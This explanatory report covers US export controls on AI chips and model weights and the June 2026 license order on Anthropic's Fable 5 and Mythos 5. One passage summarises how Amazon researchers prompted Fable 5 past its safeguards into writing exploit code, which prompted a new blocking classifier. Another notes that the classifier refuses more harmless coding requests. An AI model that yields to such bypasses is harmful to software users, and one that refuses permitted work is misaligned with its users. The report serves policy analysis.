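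President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that, hours after the announcement, Nvidia and AMD announced major deals to supply chips to Saudi Arabia. It also reports that the administration planned to negotiate chip exports country by country. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that the government lacked the staff for this approach.

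### A regulation that nobody enforced

The instruction not to enforce the rule did not remove it, so ECCN 4E091 stayed on the Commerce Control List, along with its worldwide license requirement. Baker McKenzie told its clients that it understood the entry had likely "effectively been removed", and that for compliance purposes the regulations appeared to be back to their state before January 2025.

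On that advice, the US laboratory in the earlier example could copy its weights to Osaka without using License Exception AIA or checking the data center against the federal standards. It could also send them to the Emirati company. The risk was small while the instruction stood, but BIS could have withdrawn it at any time.

Chip exporters had a more confusing problem, because the worldwide license requirement had replaced the earlier text of the regulation. After May 2025, they were supposed to ignore the printed requirement and follow the old country groups, which the regulation no longer used for this purpose.

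If a university in Abu Dhabi had wanted to buy 1,000 H100s in June 2025, the printed regulation would have let the seller export them without a license under the low-volume exception, LPP. But Baker McKenzie read the policy BIS had announced as setting aside the new exceptions along with the new requirements. On that reading, the older license requirement for the Emirates applied, and a seller who relied on the printed exception would have gone against BIS's policy.

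Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that some parts of the diffusion rule had only written down or reinforced earlier BIS guidance, which also left companies unsure whether those parts were still valid. BIS later clarified that some of the older chip controls remained in effect.

### The guidance of 13 May 2025

BIS published three guidance documents with its announcement. One was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. According to Baker McKenzie, it warned companies that they might need a license in three situations:

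- They supply chips to a cloud provider, knowing it will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or elsewhere in Country Group D:5 or Macau.
- They transfer chips within a foreign country, knowing the new holder will do the same.
- They are US persons and provide any support or service, knowing it will help such training.

In each case, the license requirement also depended on knowledge that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data center in Malaysia could therefore train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer without a license, but needed one to train a model it knew was for Chinese military intelligence. BIS added that it might put foreign companies involved in prohibited training on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, even if they had not violated the regulations.

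Because this guidance set no minimum number of operations, it could apply to the small military models that 4E091 did not cover. But it relied on what companies knew about a customer's purpose, which is easier to conceal than the size of a training run. BIS warned companies against "self-blinding", or avoiding information that would show they needed a license.

The second document concerned advanced Chinese chips, including several Huawei Ascend models. BIS presumed that developing or making these chips had violated US export controls, so a company that bought or used them could also be breaking the law. BIS issued the document on the same day it abandoned the diffusion rule's chip limits, which critics had argued would drive buyers to Huawei.

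BIS's third document described signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China, such as an unusual purchasing pattern after October 2022 or a delivery address that was only a virtual office. It recommended written assurances from customers and on-site or outside audits. These precautions were sensible but did not replace the diffusion rule's location reports and inspections for approved data centers.

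### Renting what they could not buy

Since October 2023, BIS had required a license to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The 2023 rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Lawyers writing in National Law Review (2026) say Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent the chips they could not lawfully buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, with imports far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

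The diffusion rule would have covered part of this business, because a Chinese company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model in Malaysia would have needed a license to move the weights to China. Once BIS stopped enforcing 4E091, such a company could rent the chips and move the weights to China without that license.

The lawyers suspect that some companies also smuggled chips from these countries into China, but note that renting made smuggling less necessary. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes one company suspected of diverting chips, Singapore-based Megaspeed International, which also rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies.

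### The draft rule of early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its chip policy before it replaced the diffusion rule. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200.

In late February, the Commerce Department sent a broader draft to other agencies for review. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on a Reuters report, describes stricter licensing for buyers planning larger data centers. Size was measured by the number of Nvidia GB300 chips, each with a TPP of about 54,000.

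| Size of purchase | H100 equivalent | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | About 3,400 | Accelerated approval |
| Medium-scale installations | Between the other two | Authorization before the license application, disclosure of how the buyer would use the chips, and US inspections |
| 200,000 or more GB300s for one organization in one country | About 680,000 | Negotiations with the US government, security assurances from the host government, and investment in US AI infrastructure |

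The diffusion rule had allowed a middle country the equivalent of 50,000 H100s over three years, so the draft provided for much larger exports. But it kept several of the rule's methods, including inspections and government assurances. The investment condition was new. Licenses for exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly required the buying country to match each dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in the United States. If BIS had applied the same condition elsewhere, a large data center could have cost twice as much.

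The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never progressed beyond an early stage. Tom's Hardware suggests that officials disagreed about how to balance security against spreading US technology. The draft, as Tom's Hardware describes it, dealt only with hardware, so it would not have replaced the control on weights.

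### What BIS removed in November 2026

BIS announced the remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as evidence of a split between agencies over whether to issue it. (The documents say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order had changed the government's terminology.)

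The announcement came at a tense time for chip exports. The Associated Press reported that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed these parts of the diffusion rule:

- ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights;
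- the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips;
- License Exceptions AIA and LPP;
- the authorization for data centers as validated end users.

The French developer in the earlier example no longer needed a US license under these provisions to sell its weights to a Brazilian ministry. An Indian company could also give a model trained on US-controlled chips to an Indian hospital chain without such a license. The general prohibitions on weapons programs and blacklisted parties still applied.

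The National Law Review notes that BIS kept the general validated end-user program. BIS also kept the diffusion rule's exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It could therefore have removed the country limits and kept 4E091, the control on model weights, but it chose to drop both.

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), opens with a brief explanation. In the summary, BIS says that nobody ever enforced the diffusion rule and that it is now formalizing the decision of May 2025. Neither the summary nor the list of changes after it mentions weights. The opening does not explain what had changed about weights since January 2025, when BIS determined that its new controls on chips and weights were "necessary to protect U.S. national security".

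### The limit of 12 million TPP

The main new control requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if the exporter knows the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. This includes any company that has its headquarters there or whose ultimate parent does. No license exception applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

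An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. Suppose a Japanese data center holds 20,000 H100s and rents 700 to a Chinese chatbot company, which is below the limit. If the company then rents another 100, its 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. The data center then needs a license, even though it has not bought or moved any chips, because BIS treats the change in the chips' use as an in-country transfer.

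A provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing work between sites, because BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share computing work across a network. BIS also counts indirect access. Holland & Knight quotes a passage about customers from other countries who use rented chips to train models for Chinese companies or to provide models to them, and Jones Day interprets the requirement the same way in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

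This indirect rule covers a small part of what 4E091 did. If a Singaporean developer trains models in Japan and supplies them to a Chinese company, the data center or its chip supplier may need a license for the chips used to train them. The passage does not limit this to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the license covers the chips, not the finished weights, so BIS has no direct control over whether a developer sends an already trained model to China.

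WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the diffusion rule let a company buy more than twice as much computing power in small orders without a license. The comparison is a little misleading, because Chinese companies could not use that small-order exception, and the new limit counts only computing power for companies from the restricted countries, not the chips a data center uses for other customers.

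The threshold also affects companies that train or run models far smaller than those BIS had wanted to license. At 40 percent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but they could train a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about 104 days. BIS made one exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

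An exporter must also find out who rents computing power from its customers. BIS expects it to get information about the data center's checks on its tenants, including whether any ultimately have Chinese owners. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. This requirement is much stricter than the diffusion rule's "red flag 28", under which a provider could ask a customer about exporting a model and accept the answer.

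### New controls on five countries

BIS also required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considered more likely than most countries to let chips reach prohibited buyers. When it reviews applications, BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the agency. US-headquartered recipients are exempt from the license requirement if monthly reports list the buyers, chips and quantities.

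The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or to lower their status in the export control system. Holland & Knight counts the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country with a new requirement, although the rule's summary names only five.

This approach fixes one fault of the diffusion rule, which had rationed chips to Poland and Singapore in the same way despite their very different diversion risks. Poland no longer faces any such limit. But a Brazilian hospital that wants 100 H100s is worse off, because LPP would have let it buy them without a license.

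### The two rules compared

Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) contrasts the diffusion rule's tiered, worldwide licensing with a replacement that targets remote access and diversion.

| Transaction | Diffusion rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| A US developer sends covered weights to a Brazilian ministry | License, with a presumption of denial | No license requirement for weights |
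| A Polish company buys 5,000 H100s for local customers | License, counted against Poland's allocation | No new license requirement |
| A Brazilian company buys 5,000 H100s | License, counted against Brazil's allocation | License, reviewed case by case |
| A Japanese data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Restricted for training models under 4E091 | License, except for recommender systems |
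| A US data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Checks or permission from BIS if the customer trained a covered model | Outside the new control |

The last row shows a serious gap. Lawyers writing in National Law Review point out that chips installed in the United States have not gone abroad, so the new control, as written, does not cover them. A Chinese company could rent a large cluster in Virginia, train a model above 10^26 operations and copy the weights to Beijing without needing a license under either 4E091 or the data center control. The US provider would still have to consider whether it knew of a military or weapons purpose.

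The remote-access rule covers more kinds of AI work than the diffusion rule did, but only when restricted companies rent chips abroad. It makes building a model on those chips harder but does not restrict the transfer of a finished one. This makes sense if officials expect US developers to keep their best weights private without a legal requirement. But the government was still willing to control exports of individual models, as a June 2026 order on two Anthropic models showed.

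### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS may have exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to regulate the service itself, including when non-US companies provide it.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as expanding the statute to cover access to technology through cloud services. The bill did not become law. WilmerHale reasons that BIS apparently thought it needed the extra authority. That inference is fair, though an agency can also support a bill to clarify authority it believes it already has.

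BIS's best argument is that it regulates chips, not services. The EAR have long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with an item, so requiring a license to export new chips to a data center that serves Chinese companies looks fairly conventional. The argument is weaker for chips already abroad. If a Japanese company leaves its chips in place and only accepts a new tenant, calling this a "transfer" stretches the word's ordinary meaning, although the EAR's definition does include a change of end use.

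Providers already above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition in the EAR these licenses would lift.

BIS's claims about what its earlier rules covered are more doubtful. In the new rule, BIS says the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China already applied when that entity remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Suppose a Japanese data center has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company. The rented chips are below the new 12 million limit, but under BIS's interpretation, a supplier that exported the chips for this purpose in 2024 needed a license.

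Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud services and its support for new legislation. BIS could reply that the advice concerned the cloud provider's service, while the 2023 control applied to the company exporting the chips. A court may accept that distinction, but few chip suppliers could have learned from it in 2024 that they needed a license. BIS nevertheless advises companies that violated the 2023 control to report themselves.

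## The June 2026 license order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without using ECCN 4E091, which BIS removed five months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department lifted the restriction after 18 days and never published the letter.

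Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had used an earlier version to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and about 150 more organizations were about to join.

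### From release to recall

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

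Lutnick's stated legal ground was possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter, reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

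Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

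Anthropic had a stake in that result. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had seen anything worse than what Amazon reported.

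### How the restriction ended

Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to entities on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic. In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for the models.

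Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it was the version with more safeguards. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology broadly available. Officials could check a short list of organizations but not the whole public. The two products share the same weights, so a license requirement for weights could not have distinguished between them.

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for "the Mythos or Fable models" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Miller confirmed the decision for Fox Business that evening in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

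Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic claims that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and that CAISI's testers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

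The license requirement ended for both models, though accounts of Mythos 5 can suggest otherwise. S&P Global described the reversal as partial, and in July, lawyers writing on Mondaq found Mythos 5 still limited to approved US institutions. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, and it restored access to a set of US organizations first while it negotiated with the government over its other partners, including foreign ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists both models as redeployed.

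Anthropic has since moved closer to government customers. In September its head of public-sector business, Teresa Carlson, said Mythos would become available on classified systems, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. She also said the company wanted its tools to reach the whole Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

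### Telling one company that it needs a license

BIS can inform a particular company that it needs a license for a transaction, even if the Commerce Control List does not require one. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter.

BIS had used such letters mostly for hardware. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly told US companies to get licenses before sending chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department keeps these letters private and often follows them with broader public restrictions.

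In April 2025, for example, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its own securities filing is the only public record of the letter, according to Mondaq. Sales resumed that July, again without a public document.

The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown:

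- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision mentions training compute, so BIS did not have to show that the models had reached 10^26 operations, but it had to treat a customer's use of the models as an export, reexport or transfer.

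### Whether online access is an export

The diffusion rule had let foreign customers query a model whose weights they could not hold, but the June letter covered those queries too.

Lutnick's letter required a license to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or foreign person. Mayer Brown's lawyers read it as treating access through an API as a "release" of technology, the concept behind deemed exports, so the requirement could apply even if the weights never moved. On this reading, a foreign customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives something comparable to the technology a foreign engineer receives by opening a controlled design file.

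The comparison is weak because the engineer could copy the design, whereas the customer gets only an answer and cannot run the model without Anthropic. BIS itself had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which did not become law, would have given BIS the power that Lutnick assumed in his letter it already had.

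A second problem, according to Mondaq's analysis, is that the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify an item for which the two models were necessary. BIS had partly avoided this problem by giving model weights their own entry, 4E091. Mayer Brown's lawyers believe the letter may be the first time the Commerce Department has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

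The department could make a better argument from the model's output. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for someone in Moscow, useful technical information does cross a border. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a similarly narrow reading, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and did not mean to claim power over AI models in general. But that concern would justify blocking dangerous answers, which Anthropic's classifiers already tried to do, and is a poor reason to require a license for harmless uses, such as helping a Canadian accountant with a spreadsheet.

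The letter's reach is also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. The lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreign person. The letter did not restrict Americans, and a Russian officer can use an American's account as easily as a French customer's. This weakens any argument the department might make that it had to restrict other foreigners to keep him from using their accounts.

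Outside lawyers therefore mostly doubt the reading, though the question remains open. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) considers the government's authority broad at first glance but unsettled in practice, because the models stay in the United States while people around the world use them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the statute. Lifting the restriction probably made a ruling less likely, since the company had its access back.

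### The rule and the letter compared

| | Weight controls in the diffusion rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 or more training operations | A judgment that two named models posed an unacceptable risk |
| Items covered | Closed models' weights, with some exemptions, but not online access | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including online access |
| Countries | All, with a license exception for companies from listed countries | All, and foreign nationals inside the United States |
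| Publicity | Full text in the Federal Register | None; reporters obtained copies |
| Review policy | Presumption of denial for companies based outside the listed countries | None reported, only instructions for applying |
| Right to comment | 120 days, after the rule had taken effect | None |

The letter restricted allied companies and foreign employees more than the diffusion rule, which had largely exempted them. For two weeks in June, Anthropic needed a license to let its own foreign engineers use a model the letter covered.

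The diffusion rule and the license order differ less in the right to comment than they seem to, because BIS abandoned the rule two days before its comment period closed. But companies could read the rule, prepare for four months and object publicly to particular paragraphs, whereas Anthropic had to comply with the order on a Friday evening.

### The case for acting by letter

Speed is the letter's clearest advantage. Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday, and the government had them offline by Friday night. Writing a rule takes months, during which someone who had found a serious flaw in the safeguards could have used it. The government can also withdraw a letter quickly, as it did here.

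A letter also lets officials respond to what a particular model can do. A compute threshold could not have accounted for someone finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. ECCN 4E091 would not have helped even if BIS had been enforcing it, because the concern was customers using the model on Anthropic's servers.

But the quality of the judgment then matters a great deal. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow flaw, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. The second claim depends on its view that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses. That view is plausible, and it suggests officials should ask how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can already do. After the dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring bypasses by how much they add, how many kinds of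 attack they allow, and how easily people can find and use them.

Export law is also an awkward way to deal with a faulty safeguard, because it can only restrict foreigners' access. An American criminal could have used the technique just as easily as a foreign one. The order protected against American criminals only by accident, because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones.

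### Secrecy and uneven treatment

Other developers could not tell from the letter what to avoid. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

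Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. BIS could therefore impose a license requirement with fewer checks than a company's application for the license would go through.

Secrecy also raises suspicion about the government's motives. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Later events somewhat weaken that speculation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's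 request and called the limit a short-term step.

The OpenAI release shows that one letter can have wide effects. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, asks how voluntary that system can be, since Anthropic had given officials an early look at its model and still received the letter. Kessler testified that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

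*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could move toward such standards by identifying the technical features of concern and publishing a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items without a permanent classification. This would be nearly as fast as a letter, and every developer could read the control. The November remote-access rule dealt with chips instead.

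### Allies and the off switch

The order imposed the same license requirement on a British hospital as on a Russian intelligence agency. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. A better contract would not have preserved their access, because Anthropic had to obey the US government whatever it had promised its customers. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but its British staff could not use the model without a license under the letter's wording.

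President Macron raised the problem at the G7 summit in June, at a lunch with President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mondaq, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies themselves. His point about the companies is persuasive, because a foreign bank choosing a model to build on has to consider the chance of another such order, even though this one lasted less than three weeks.

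The risk extends beyond lost business to cyber defense. Axios reports that the withdrawal set back allies' cyber capabilities, since Mythos 5 is a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defense, and that the June order demonstrated a dependence that had been theoretical. They say a country that loses a frontier model today is not suddenly defenseless, but its exposure grows as the models improve.

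Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could adopt the obvious remedy of training their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend several partial measures, including negotiating guarantees of access, pooling resources in regional projects, running models on domestic hardware, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback.

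Running a closed US model on domestic hardware would require its weights, which developers rarely share. Even with 4E091 gone, the Commerce Department could block a particular transfer by sending another letter.

That leaves open-weight models, but the best of these are Chinese and carry their own political risk. As of 7 July, Chinese officials had been meeting with the country's AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licenses for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a Reuters report cited in Stratfor's *China* (2026). Beijing could keep users from getting the next version of a model, though it could not take back weights they had already downloaded.
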